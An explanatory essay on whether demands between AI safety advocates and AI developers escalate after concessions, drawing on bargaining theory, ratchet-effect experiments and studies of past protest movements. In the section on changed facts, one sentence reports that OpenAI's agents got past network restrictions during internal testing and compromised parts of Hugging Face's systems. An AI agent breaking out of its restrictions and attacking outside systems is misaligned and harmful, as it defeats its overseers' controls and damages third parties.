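# How AI safety advocates and AI developers respond to each other's commitments, and why demands escalate

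## Who demands what of whom, and when is a demand escalating?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, have publicly promised to test models for dangerous abilities, to tell the public how they manage the risks, and in some cases to stop building if they cannot manage them. Advocates, meaning people and groups outside these companies who want AI development made safer, slowed or stopped, have usually answered that the promises fell short. Lawmakers have also made concessions, mostly by softening bills the companies disliked, and some companies have responded by asking for more.

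Each camp accuses the other of moving the goalposts, or changing the test once someone is close to passing it. The Internet Governance Project (2026), an internet policy research group, wrote that most AI "doomers" had retreated from predicting extinction to predicting the end of all human jobs, and that Anthropic had then revived the old call for a pause with more rational-sounding arguments. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital-rights group, uses the phrase to describe the companies' own safety frameworks. Judging these charges requires knowing who asked for what, and when.

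### The parties

Developers want room to release their models and, increasingly, rules they can accept. By July 2026, the people with the most to lose from a slowdown were lobbying hardest for regulation, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Critics suspected that this was because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups don't. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government to have the release of unsafe models "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

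Developers also pay for opposite sides of the same elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", while OpenAI executives were calling for federal safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs*, 2026). OpenAI said the gift was personal. Anthropic gave at least $40 million to Public First Action, which fights preemption, meaning a federal law that stops US states from making their own laws on the same matter. Employees sometimes make demands without waiting for their employers. More than 1,200 of them signed a July 2026 statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI should that become necessary (Fortune, 2026).

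Some advocates want developers to disclose what they test and what goes wrong, and want lawmakers to make that disclosure compulsory. Encode, a small American group, sponsored or helped pass three state laws: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to be open about their safety measures, and Illinois's SB 315, which adds outside audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has a longer and milder list. In *Our Priorities*, it asks for tests of dangerous capabilities, protection for whistleblowers, and no preemption "until and unless" strong federal guardrails exist. That condition is unusual in this dispute because it lets the other side know in advance roughly what would end the objection. Other groups prefer threats. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Guardrails Action warned politicians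 they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation. These groups also differ over whose money they will take. Encode refuses donations from corporations and from executives at the top AI companies, while Public First Action is funded largely by Anthropic.

Other advocates want a pause or a ban. PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty that every UN member would sign, an international agency to approve large training runs, and an indefinite halt to training general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, "until we know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research centre that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, is also in this camp. These advocates disagree about tactics and how to view the companies. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, while hunger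 strikers have camped outside developers' offices. An organiser at PauseAI's American branch complained, in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that some people in AI safety still sort the companies into "good guys" and "bad guys" when all of them are in the same race.

Lawmakers want developers to comply and want enough support from both camps to pass legislation, but they disagree about what it should contain. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Gage's *The AI Factions*, a guide to American AI politics, counts that fight among the main flashpoints. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, later offered a trade, which Leicht's *The Flood* describes as a federal version of the most ambitious state laws in exchange for the preemption that industry had long wanted. Demand Progress,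 a campaign group, and more than 130 other organisations asked congressional leaders to reject it. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders wants a moratorium on data centres, a position that puts him and his allies at odds with centrist Democrats, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

Other groups oppose most or all regulation. The super PAC Leading the Future, whose other large donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, planned to spend up to $125 million on candidates who favour a single national approach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects to any new regulator. He calls the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicts that it would create long queues of models awaiting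 approval and give China an advantage (Fortune, 2026). This camp mostly wants the public to stop believing safety advocates. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 tweets attacking advocates and traced much of the traffic to accounts with ties to industry groups and the White House. Johnston is an advocate himself, and he also found heavy posters with no known industry ties. Like the left, the political right is divided. More than 60 Trump allies, including Steve Bannon, asked the president to test and approve the most powerful models before release, as Axios reported in *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026).

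The claim that "the industry asked for regulation and then fought it" can be true even if no single company did both. The same applies to claims about "the safety movement".

### Six terms

A *commitment* is a public promise about future conduct, whether or not anyone can enforce it. A *concession* is a move by one side towards something the other side has asked for. An act can be both, but a company that publishes a safety policy nobody requested has made only a commitment. When California's legislators amended SB 53 in September 2025, they conceded a good deal without promising anything about the future. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the changes, which included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

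A party *escalates* when it makes a stronger demand on the same matter after receiving a concession to its earlier demand. It *restates* when it repeats the same demand after a concession that met only part of it.

A *maximal position* is the strongest demand on a matter, such as a ban on superintelligence (AI that outdoes humans at nearly everything) or no regulation at all. A *strategic demand* is one that a party sets above what it would accept, in order to gain in bargaining. People often confuse the two. PauseAI's permanent halt is close to maximal, but nothing in its proposal suggests that the group would accept less. A modest demand can look strategic. Gage describes a proposed "token tax" on AI use as pressure "to bring labs to the negotiating table", though the tax's supporters may simply want the tax. Escalation is easier to establish than strategy because it leaves a dated record,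 while parties usually keep private what they would have accepted.

### Four things that look like escalation

In an invented case, a developer called Larkfield agrees on a Monday to publish the safety tests it runs on each model before release. On Tuesday, a group called Open Record asks for an independent firm to audit the tests and report whether Larkfield ran them properly. People at Larkfield will feel cheated. Whether they have reason to depends on what happened before Tuesday.

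If Open Record campaigned for publication and never mentioned audits, Larkfield is right to call Tuesday's request an escalation. The escalation is even clearer if the group said that publication would be enough. If the group called publication "a first step", Larkfield had fair warning that more would follow, but the request for audits is still new, because the group had only hinted at further demands.

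Now suppose that Open Record's letter of the year before had asked for both published tests and outside audits, and Larkfield granted one of the two. When the group asks for the other a day later, it is repeating part of its original demand, even if the request sounds ungrateful so soon.

Encode's record is a similar real case. In 2024 the group, then called Encode Justice, co-sponsored California's SB 1047, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. The bill would have required developers to hire a third-party auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 California passed SB 53, a transparency law that Encode sponsored. In 2026 Encode helped pass the Illinois law, which requires leading developers to submit their safety frameworks to annual independent audits, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains.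 On this evidence, Encode went back to a demand it had lost, though it would seem to have escalated from disclosure to audits if we looked only at its record since 2025. A 2025 statement in which Encode called SB 53 sufficient would change this conclusion.

When a group repeats its demand for an AI pause, a developer could fairly say that the demand has become harder to meet, but not that the group has raised it. Pause AI UK marched through London in February 2026 and again in November, and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that it asked for a pause both times. When campaigners first proposed a halt at the level of GPT-4, developers would have had to forgo their next model. Today they would have to forgo several generations of work.

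**A new party may make a stronger demand.** Perhaps Open Record had never asked Larkfield for anything, and another group had campaigned for the published tests. Larkfield now faces more pressure than it did on Monday, and its annoyance is understandable, but no one has gone back on a request. This pattern goes back to the first large public campaign, in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that he had not signed because the letter was "asking for too little to solve it". A developer reading both in the same week might have felt that the demand had doubled, when two parties had each made one demand.

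The Internet Governance Project's complaint runs into this difficulty. It treats the people who wrote the 2023 letter, an unnamed majority of "doomers" and Anthropic as one speaker who keeps changing the story. Some individuals may well have changed theirs, but the Project needs to give names and dates to support the charge. Advocates make the same mistake when they hold Anthropic to account for what Brockman's donations paid for. But this defence has a limit. If Open Record had signed the other group's letter, it had made that group's demand its own, and it couldn't claim on Tuesday to be a new party.

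A group may raise its demand because the facts changed. Suppose Open Record is content with Larkfield's publication until Monday night, when a journalist shows that Larkfield left out a failed test. Open Record then asks for auditors because it has learned that Larkfield's own account is unreliable. If this discovery would have led Open Record to ask for auditors even if Larkfield had conceded nothing, the concession didn't cause the request.

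Such discoveries are common in AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions during internal testing and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. That gave people who had trusted developers' own tests in June an obvious reason to want outside inspectors in August. But AI changes so fast that a party wanting to ask for more can always cite some new fact. To justify a new demand, the fact therefore has to be specific, come after the earlier demand, and bear on what is being requested. A hidden test failure is relevant to audits, for example, but a general sense that models have become more powerful could be used to justify almost any demand. Developers who drop a promise and cite changed circumstances have to meet the same standard.

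**A demand that an old promise be kept.** Last, suppose that Larkfield's own policy promised outside audits two years ago and a later edition quietly left them out. Open Record may never have campaigned for audits, since Larkfield had already promised them. Its request on Tuesday looks new, but it is only asking Larkfield to do what it said it would. A current example is Anthropic's scaling policy, its published rules on which safeguards it needs before it builds or releases more capable models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says the old version included a commitment to pause if the company could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic revised the policy in 2026, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many close observers think the company broke its word. Whether or not they are right, a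 protester who asks Anthropic to restore the pledge is not escalating, though one who asks for a stricter pledge may be.

### The rule

A demand counts as an escalation when the answer to each of these questions is yes.

1. Is it the same party? The person or organisation now asking must have made, or signed, the earlier demand.
2. Is it the same matter? Shared vocabulary isn't enough. Gage points out that "accountability" means model evaluations to one camp and antitrust cases and subpoenas to another, so two demands for accountability may have nothing to do with each other.
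3. Did the other side meet the earlier demand? The wording of that demand decides, since a party that has moved the goalposts will always say that the first goal didn't count. If Open Record asked for full test results and Larkfield released a two-page summary, the answer is no.
4. Is the later demand stronger? The comparison covers everything the party wants, including what it has already received and what the other side had already promised.

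A demand that follows new facts can pass all four tests, so it needs an exception, on the strict terms given above. If nobody can find out what a party asked for earlier, the entry should be "unknown". Open Record's entry would be "unknown" if Tuesday's press release were the only source.

The group Stop the AI Race is a good test of the rule. In March 2026 its protesters wanted the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to commit publicly to a conditional pause, as Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) reported. By November they wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. The party is the same, the subject is close enough, and a ban is stronger than a conditional pause. But the companies had not promised to pause, so the answer to the rule's third question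 is no. The most that several of their leaders had endorsed was pacing, which means slowing the improvement of AI without stopping it. The group's demand grew, but not because the companies had conceded the earlier one.

The same rule applies to companies. A developer escalates if it lobbies for federal rules that preempt state ones, gets them, and then works to gut the federal rules. If it had said from the start that it wanted preemption and no federal rules, the same work would not be an escalation, though its opponents might dislike it just as much.

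## Why might a concession bring a larger demand?

A party that has just got what it asked for should have less reason to press, so escalation needs explaining. People have long worried that concessions invite larger demands. When Sparta gave Athens an ultimatum, Pericles told the Athenians, "If you give in, you will immediately be confronted with some greater demand." Machiavelli thought much the same about yielding to threats. *Rational Appeasement* (Treisman 2004) traces the idea from Pericles and Machiavelli to Churchill's remark about the man who feeds a crocodile, hoping it will eat him last.

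A concession may bring a larger demand because the side that receives it learns something, grows stronger, or starts hoping for more. Other large demands are a bargaining tactic, in which the asker starts high and plans to come down.

### Showing that compliance was cheap

When someone performs well, he shows that he could do more, and whoever sets the terms may then raise them. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and people who expect it hold back from the start. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) introduces it by quoting an employee of a large American tyre plant around 1930. Workers in his department were paid by the piece, and when they pushed their earnings up to $12 a day, the company immediately cut the rate. They now knew that the company would pay at most $7 a day, so they worked slowly to avoid earning more.

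The same logic applies to Larkfield, the invented developer, and Open Record, the group that wants it to publish its safety tests. Suppose a public campaign would do Larkfield 5 units of harm, counting lost customers and wasted staff time. Publishing the tests would do it 1 unit of harm if they contain nothing sensitive and 6 if they would reveal its methods to rivals. Larkfield knows which is true, and Open Record doesn't.

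If publication would cost Larkfield 6 because it has real secrets to protect, it refuses and endures the campaign, which costs 5. If publication would cost only 1, Larkfield still refuses, because accepting would lead to a larger demand. Only a company with a low publication cost would accept, so accepting would reveal that Larkfield's cost is low. Open Record would then ask for outside audits, which would cost Larkfield 4.5. Larkfield would agree to those too, since another campaign would cost 5, and its total cost would be 5.5. Refusing at the start would cost 5 if Open Record ran one campaign and moved on.

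This outcome is bad for both sides. Larkfield loses 5 to avoid losing 1, and Open Record runs a campaign and gets no tests. Larkfield would publish if it had assurance, a believable promise that Open Record would stop there. Outsiders also learn very little from the refusal, since they can't tell whether publication would have been a burden.

The result depends heavily on the numbers, though. If the audits cost less than 4, Larkfield concedes both times. It also publishes if it thinks the second demand is likely but not certain. If the probability of that demand is *q*, publishing costs 1 + 4.5*q* on average, which is less than 5 as long as *q* is below about 89%. And if a refusal would bring two campaigns, refusing costs 10, while conceding twice still costs 5.5. So a developer that refuses a small request on these grounds has to believe that the larger request is almost certain and that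 the campaigners won't keep campaigning if it refuses. Pause AI UK's repeated marches suggest that campaigners often keep going.

The standard version of the theory comes from central planning. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, described a planner who pays a firm a bonus for output without knowing whether the firm is productive, and who rewrites the terms after seeing the first period's output. A productive firm can pass for an unproductive one by making less. That costs it some profit today, which we can call *A*. In return it gets easier terms tomorrow, and the terms are easier the more firmly the planner believes that the firm is unproductive. Three outcomes are possible:

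- The firm always hides if *A* is no larger than what it gains tomorrow from a planner who has learned nothing.
- It always reveals itself if *A* is at least as large as what it would gain from a planner who is sure that it is unproductive.
- It hides some of the time if *A* falls between the two.

In Larkfield's case *A* is 4, the difference between the campaign and the cheap publication, and hiding saves it a second demand worth 4.5.

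Freixas and colleagues also showed that the planner never loses by announcing in advance how it will revise the terms, since it can always announce what it would have done anyway. They said real planners rarely do this because they can change their minds at will, their successors may not feel bound, and new information keeps arriving that nobody could have written into the plan. An advocacy group has all of these problems and also can't speak for other groups.

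A strong ratchet effect leaves few traces in the historical record because the concession never happens, so it is easier to see in a laboratory. Charness and colleagues ran their experiment with 159 people in France. Some played firms that rented out a food stand, others played talented workers who ran it, and a computer played the less talented workers. The rent was low for the first week. The firm then saw how much the worker had produced and set a low or a high rent for the next two weeks. A talented worker who produced a lot in the first week and then faced the high rent earned 69 in total. One who held back that week and kept the low rent earned 92.5.

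As the theory predicts, the firms set the high rent after 92.5% of high outputs and only 11.9% of low ones. Most of the workers anticipated this. They chose high output 92.9% of the time when there was no second stage, but only 37.9% of the time when there was. The effect almost disappeared when Charness and colleagues added competition. Workers who could choose between two firms always chose high output, and so did 88.4% of those who had to compete with another worker for one firm. Hiding one's ability helps only people who expect to keep dealing with the same counterpart and have no alternative. The version without competition is probably closer to an AI developer's position, because a developer can move its headquarters but can't easily replace its critics.

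Other tests have found weaker effects. Charness and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Ananish Chaudhuri in which most participants naively revealed themselves, and the people setting the terms often failed to take advantage. *Gaming against Managers in Incentive Systems* (Cooper, 1999) compared Chinese students with Chinese managers who knew such planning targets from their own work, and both groups moved only gradually and incompletely towards hiding. People seem to need some experience of the ratchet before they guard against it.

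*The Ratchet Effect* (Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2024) used nine annual surveys of company managers, from 2011 to 2019. As expected, companies raised a manager's targets after a good year. But managers who had done well also found their next target easier to reach, so the researchers rejected the ratchet hypothesis. The pattern was clearer where managers could rely on long-term promises. A larger demand can therefore be easier to meet. A developer that has grown tenfold since 2023 may find outside audits less of a strain today than a short safety report was then, and a fair comparison of the two demands has to allow for that growth.

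### Handing over strength

A concession can also make the other side better able to win the next one. Territory is the standard example, since land is valuable in itself and also provides soldiers and taxes. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states that repeatedly divide a territory. In each round, one state proposes a division and the other either accepts it or goes to war. The more land a state held in the previous round, the more likely it is to win a war.

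In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land. The proposing state can take a slice of *c*(1 − *δ*)² in every round, where *c* is the harm a war would do to the other state and *δ* is how much that state values the next round compared with this one. Suppose a war does as much harm as losing one round's enjoyment of the whole territory, so that *c* is 1, and that *δ* is 0.9. Each slice is one hundredth of the territory, which is too little for the other state to fight over. After fifty rounds, a proposing state that began with half of the land has all of it.

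If land brought no military advantage, the same state would take a tenth of the territory in the first round and never ask for more. So when concessions affect power, the weaker side resists harder and each demand shrinks, but the other side keeps making demands.

Whether the demands eventually stop depends on how much strength each gain adds. If extra land improves the odds of winning by only half as much as before, and costs are the same, the first slice is a little under two hundredths, later slices get smaller, and the division settles at about 70 to 30. If extra land improves the odds steeply, the division doesn't settle partway, and the side that starts clearly ahead ends up with nearly everything. Fearon found that this pattern holds under many bargaining procedures, as long as either side can choose to fight in any round.

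In his model, states avoid war as long as they can make each concession small enough. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as a river crossing or the Golan Heights, would suddenly make the state receiving it much stronger, and that state can't make a binding promise not to use its new strength. Both states might prefer a deal in which the stronger one takes the land and then restrains itself, but nobody can enforce that deal.

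A published safety test gives advocates a little more evidence for their next request. A federal agency with the power to block AI releases would shift bargaining power much more, since anyone who later gained influence over it could impose large demands without passing another law. By Fearon's reasoning, developers might quietly concede on reports but fight hard against the agency, even if its first rules were mild. The same reasoning applies to lawmakers who make concessions to developers, because a company that saves money under a softer law can spend it on the next election.

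The analogy has limits, because no campaign group can conquer a company, and winning can also weaken a movement if its supporters decide the job is done and stop campaigning.

Strength can also shift without any concession. *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell 1996) considers a declining state, such as Britain in the 1930s, facing a rising rival whose aims it doesn't know. Giving way makes sense if the rival wants only a little, but if the rival wants everything, it makes sense to fight early, because the declining state grows weaker each year. The declining state generally responds with a series of concessions. To an outsider it may seem to be learning nothing, but each concession can be a reasonable bet that the rival's aims are limited.

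There is some experimental evidence that people act on the fear of later demands. The political scientist Tingley had participants repeatedly divide a resource while their bargaining strength changed. A greater chance of further rounds led to more wasteful conflict, although theorists often expect a longer future together to encourage cooperation. The experiment doesn't show how often the other side's strength comes from a concession.

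Refusing a demand can also use up the strength needed to resist later ones. Treisman's model has a central power, such as an empire, facing two possible challengers in turn. With unlimited resources, it would often do better to fight the first, if only to deter the second. If its resources are limited, that fight may leave it too weak to deter anyone, and it then does better to give the first challenger what it wants. Treisman argues that selective concessions slowed the break-up of the British Empire, while Spain under Philip IV sped up its own decline by fighting for its reputation. Machiavelli also limited his warning to rulers with one enemy, and thought a ruler with several would be wiser to hand something over to one of them. Developers have several critics at once, including copyright holders, unions and child-safety groups as well as AI safety advocates. Satisfying one of them may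 make it easier to hold out against the others.

### Raising hopes, or inviting something in return

Larkfield's troubles came from what Open Record could work out about its costs. A simpler explanation requires no such inference. In 1960 the psychologist Sidney Siegel and the economist Lawrence Fouraker proposed that bargainers have a target, which they called a level of aspiration, and adjust it as they watch the other side. A bargainer aims higher and concedes less when an opponent gives way quickly, and aims lower when the opponent stands firm.

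Siegel and Fouraker had pairs of students act as buyer and seller and bargain over price and quantity by passing written bids. In one experiment, they told one member of each pair that he would win the chance to double his money if he earned at least $6.10, while the other needed only $2.10. Students with the higher target earned about $6.25 on average and those with the lower target about $3.35, so aiming higher evidently raised earnings. But the experimenters set the targets, so the result doesn't show whether seeing an opponent concede is enough to make a bargainer raise his target.

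*Artifacts in the Siegel-Fouraker Study of Bargaining and Group Decision Making*, a later critique, argued that design flaws severely limit how far this work can be generalised. It mainly targeted a different finding, that pairs settle on the quantity that is best for both even when each knows only his own payoffs.

Later experiments came closer to the missing step by varying the opponent's behaviour. In 1974, Gary Yukl studied the effects of an opponent's opening offer and of the size and frequency of later concessions. His is one of several studies in which a tough opening won more from the other side than a soft one, as the theory predicts. Findings about what happens after the opening are less consistent. In *Determinants of bargaining behavior in a bilateral monopoly situation*, Druckman, Zechmeister and Solomon had boys at a summer camp buy from simulated sellers. The seller's rate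 of conceding affected the boys more than the size of his first concession did. In *Effects of extremity of offers and concession rate* (1972), Benton, Kelley and Liebling had 278 students bargain with an opponent by exchanging only numerical demands, with no obviously fair split to settle on. According to the psychologist Robert Cialdini's later account, an opponent who opened with an extreme demand and then came down won more from the students than one who made a moderate demand and held to it. The tough opening may have lowered what the students hoped to get, as the theory predicts, but they may also have been conceding in return for the opponent's concessions.

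In 1962 Charles Osgood, another psychologist, set out a plan for winding down the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union that relied on the recipient of a concession returning it. He called the plan graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule whatever the other side does, and invites a response without insisting on one. It keeps enough weapons to defend itself throughout. If the other side responds, the next step can be bigger. Siegel and Fouraker would instead expect the recipient of a concession to ask for more.

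Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick tested GRIT in 1968 with a laboratory arms race in which players could turn missiles into factories. Players facing a programmed opponent that disarmed slightly further than they had cooperated more than real players facing each other. Supporters of GRIT also point to June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. By August the Americans, Soviets and British had signed a treaty banning such tests. However, the three had been negotiating for years, so Kennedy's announcement was only partly responsible.

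I think both predictions can be right, because they concern different kinds of concession. In a laboratory price negotiation, the bargainer sees a stranger lower an asking price and can only conclude that the stranger had room to lower it. Osgood's state explains its concession beforehand, which makes it hard to mistake for a collapse. A developer that publishes its tests on a date it announced a year ago resembles Osgood's state, while one that publishes them two days after an embarrassing headline is more like the stranger.

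### Asking for too much on purpose

People's readiness to return a concession can also be exploited. In *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* (Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues, 1975), researchers asked students on a university campus to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for a couple of hours. When this was the only request, 17% agreed. Other students were first asked to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. All of them refused, but 50% then agreed to the zoo trip. Making the larger request first became known as the door-in-the-face technique.

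Cialdini and colleagues concluded that people agreed to the zoo trip because they saw the smaller request as a concession and felt they should make one in return. To test whether the trip simply sounded easy after two years of counselling, the researchers described both requests to a third group before asking for either, and only 25% agreed to the trip. In a second experiment, about 11% agreed when one person made the large request and a different person made the small one, against 56% when the same person made both. In a third, following a refusal with another request of the same size got no more agreement than asking once.

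In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) directly repeated the original experiment in another country 45 years later and found the same effect, with similarly high rates of agreement.

The average effect across many studies is more modest. A 1998 meta-analysis by O'Keefe and Hale put it at a correlation of about 0.10, roughly the difference between 45% and 55% of people saying yes. The effect was larger when the same person made both requests, for the same beneficiary, with no delay. Thomas Feeley's 2012 review added a more important qualification. As Medical Xpress (2012) summarised it, the technique gets people to agree but does far less to make them hand over the money. Most commitments in the AI dispute are agreements of this kind, made in public and carried out later, if at all.

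Door-in-the-face can't explain escalation itself, because the demand shrinks, and it shrinks after a refusal rather than a concession. But it can produce something that looks like escalation. Suppose Open Record asks for a pause in training, settles for published tests, and asks for the pause again a year later. Larkfield will feel that the group has increased its demands, but under the rule in the previous section this is a restatement, because the group asked for the pause at the start.

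The reverse tactic, called foot-in-the-door, does predict growing demands. The asker gets agreement to something small and then asks for something bigger. JoVE, a publisher of teaching videos, gives the example of a salesperson who sells you a discounted phone and then suggests the most expensive data plan. The usual explanation is that people like to act consistently with what they have already agreed to. In Freedman and Fraser's classic 1966 study, 17% of Californian householders agreed to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front garden, compared with 76% of those who had earlier agreed to display a tiny sign on the same subject. Later meta-analyses found much smaller average effects. Someone using this technique has the bigger request in mind from the start, whereas in the ratchet effect the concession prompts the asker to think of it.

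### When to expect more, the same or less

These mechanisms give different forecasts for the same concession, depending on the circumstances.

| Mechanism | A larger demand follows if... | The demand stays the same if... | A smaller demand follows if... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratchet effect | giving way shows that compliance was cheap, and nothing binds the asker to stop | everyone already knew what compliance would cost | the asker learns that compliance cost more than it had thought |
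| Shifting power | the gain makes the asker stronger, and further gains would too | the gain adds no strength, or the two sides have reached a stable division | the asker holds more than it can defend, or its supporters drift away |
| Aspirations | the other side gives way faster than the asker expected | it gives way at about the expected pace | it stands firm |
| Returned concessions | the other side has hardened, and the asker matches it | the asker thinks the concession was forced or trivial | the asker sees a voluntary concession and can afford to return it |
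| Door-in-the-face | this tactic gives no reason for one, since the asker opened at its highest | the other side accepts the opening request | the other side refuses the opening request |
| Foot-in-the-door | the other side agrees to the small request | the other side refuses, and the asker tries the small request again | this tactic gives no reason for one |

Gerardi and Maestri, in *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, found that when a firm and its workers are very patient and the firm thinks productive workers are rare, it offers every worker the same contract. Advocates who believe that few developers could comply easily might likewise settle on one modest demand for all of them.

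A quick and painless concession is the riskiest kind. It shows that compliance was easy, raises the other side's hopes, and gives them little reason to feel that they owe anything in return. A concession that plainly hurts the developer should reduce all three problems. But what a developer finds most painful to give up, such as control over when it releases a model, may also strengthen its critics most. A developer worried about escalation therefore has to consider what the other side could do with a concession, as well as how it will look.

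## What happened when earlier movements won concessions?

Researchers have counted protests, boycotts and shareholder resolutions against hundreds of companies, but they have seldom recorded what each group had demanded the year before. Their counts show whether a company that gives way faces more or less pressure afterwards, but not how often concessions lead groups to escalate their demands.

### Protest after a victory

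American electricity companies planned 237 nuclear reactors from 1953 onwards and cancelled 108 of them, so opponents of nuclear power won and lost many local fights. Piazza and Perretti (2020), in *Firm behavior and the evolution of activism*, matched these decisions to 341 antinuclear protests that the *New York Times* reported between 1960 and 1995. They followed counties within 100 miles of a proposed reactor over time, so lasting differences between counties couldn't explain the results. Each nearby cancellation was associated with a 27% rise in antinuclear protest. Each completed reactor was associated with a 14% fall in antinuclear protest and a 2.3% rise in protests about other causes, which suggests that some defeated campaigners moved on to those causes.

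In 1974 Sam Lovejoy, a farmer in Montague, Massachusetts, sabotaged the weather tower at the site of a proposed nuclear plant, then turned himself in with a four-page statement of his reasons. The company postponed the plant indefinitely the next year. Lovejoy and others later founded the Clamshell Alliance to oppose a plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, where about 2,000 people demonstrated in 1977 and police arrested more than 1,400. Protests then spread to two working plants near Montague that had run without controversy, and the Seabrook plant opened in 1990 despite the opposition.

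None of this counts as escalation under the four-question rule. Stopping the Montague plant met only the demand to stop that plant, and if Lovejoy had opposed nuclear power everywhere from the start, he was repeating a demand that nobody had met. But the industry still faced more protest after one company gave way, which would matter to a manager deciding whether to cancel a reactor.

The percentages describe rare events, since Piazza and Perretti had at most 341 protests in 58,734 yearly observations of counties, or fewer than six per thousand. They also counted every cancelled reactor as a victory for the protesters, including any that a company dropped because it cost too much. They checked the *New York Times* against some 1,400 local newspapers and found that coverage rose and fell in much the same way. They expect the pattern to hold for fights over particular sites, and less so for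 movements with open-ended goals, which often keep going through repeated defeats. Campaigns against data centres are fights over particular sites, but most AI safety advocacy is not.

Concessions by governments have also been followed by more protest. Early in 2018 teachers in West Virginia went on strike for better pay and conditions, and strikes followed in Oklahoma and Kentucky. Piazza and Perretti cite these strikes as an example of success encouraging more protest, since the teachers largely got what they asked for and others across the country then mobilised. Most of those others had not taken part in the West Virginia strike but had learned from it that striking could work.

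Concessions can be followed by more unrest, as happened after Russia emancipated its serfs in 1861. The political scientists Evgeny Finkel, Scott Gehlbach and Tricia Olsen compared disturbances among former serfs and among peasants the reform didn't cover, before and after it took effect. Unrest among the former serfs rose sharply. The researchers attribute this to disappointment with the terms and to the local nobility's influence over how the reform was carried out. Records of peasant unrest are a rough measure, since nervous officials may have reported more of it.

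The former serfs gained personal freedom but had to pay for land that many of them already regarded as theirs. The reform gave them only part of what they wanted, so in the unrest that followed they seem to have been repeating old demands more than making new ones. Developers run a similar risk when they announce a safety policy in broad terms, then write the details and judge their compliance themselves.

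### Who gets asked next

*Good Firms, Good Targets* (King and McDonnell, 2015) found that companies with a reputable, socially responsible image were more likely to face boycotts. According to Sharon Gilad's review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the risk rose with both a company's general reputation and the number of socially responsible activities it had announced in the previous six months.

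King and McDonnell offer two explanations for why companies that advertise their good conduct might attract boycotts. The advertising raises expectations, so any lapse is more noticeable and does more damage. Activists also want attention for their cause, and boycotting an admired company attracts more of it. Both explanations apply even if the company has conceded nothing. Much of what companies announce is unrequested, and some of it is meant to avoid the subject activists are raising. In earlier work on boycotts, McDonnell and King distinguish concessions from publicity about good works, which protects a company's image without admitting that the activists have a point. A company might also announce good works because it expects trouble, in which case the announcement didn't cause the boycott.

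Gilad finds the result troubling because it leaves irresponsible companies under little pressure to improve. AI has a similar problem, since critics could accuse Anthropic of abandoning a pledge to pause but can't accuse a developer that never made such a pledge.

David Baron and Daniel Diermeier built the best-known models of how activists choose targets and demands. In these models, a group threatens to harm a company if it refuses a demand and promises a reward, such as public praise, if it agrees. The company agrees when the demand costs no more than the harm it avoids plus the reward it gets. Suppose that Open Record can do Larkfield 5 units of harm and offer it praise worth 1. Larkfield will then accept any demand that costs it up to 6, and a group that knows this will ask for something close to 6. This holds for a single campaign with a definite end. If Open Record can threaten the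 same harm again next year, it can win another demand of the same size, and Larkfield's first concession will have protected it for only a year.

*Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition* takes the same approach, extending a model of activist campaigns to two possible targets. It predicts that activists choosing between companies in different industries will tend to target the one with the weaker reputation or the one that cares more about its reputation. The prediction about weak reputations is hard to reconcile with King and McDonnell's boycott results, which fit better with the idea that activists pick companies with more to lose from bad publicity. That idea also explains why campaigners often target a well-known shop or restaurant chain when one of its suppliers is doing the harm.

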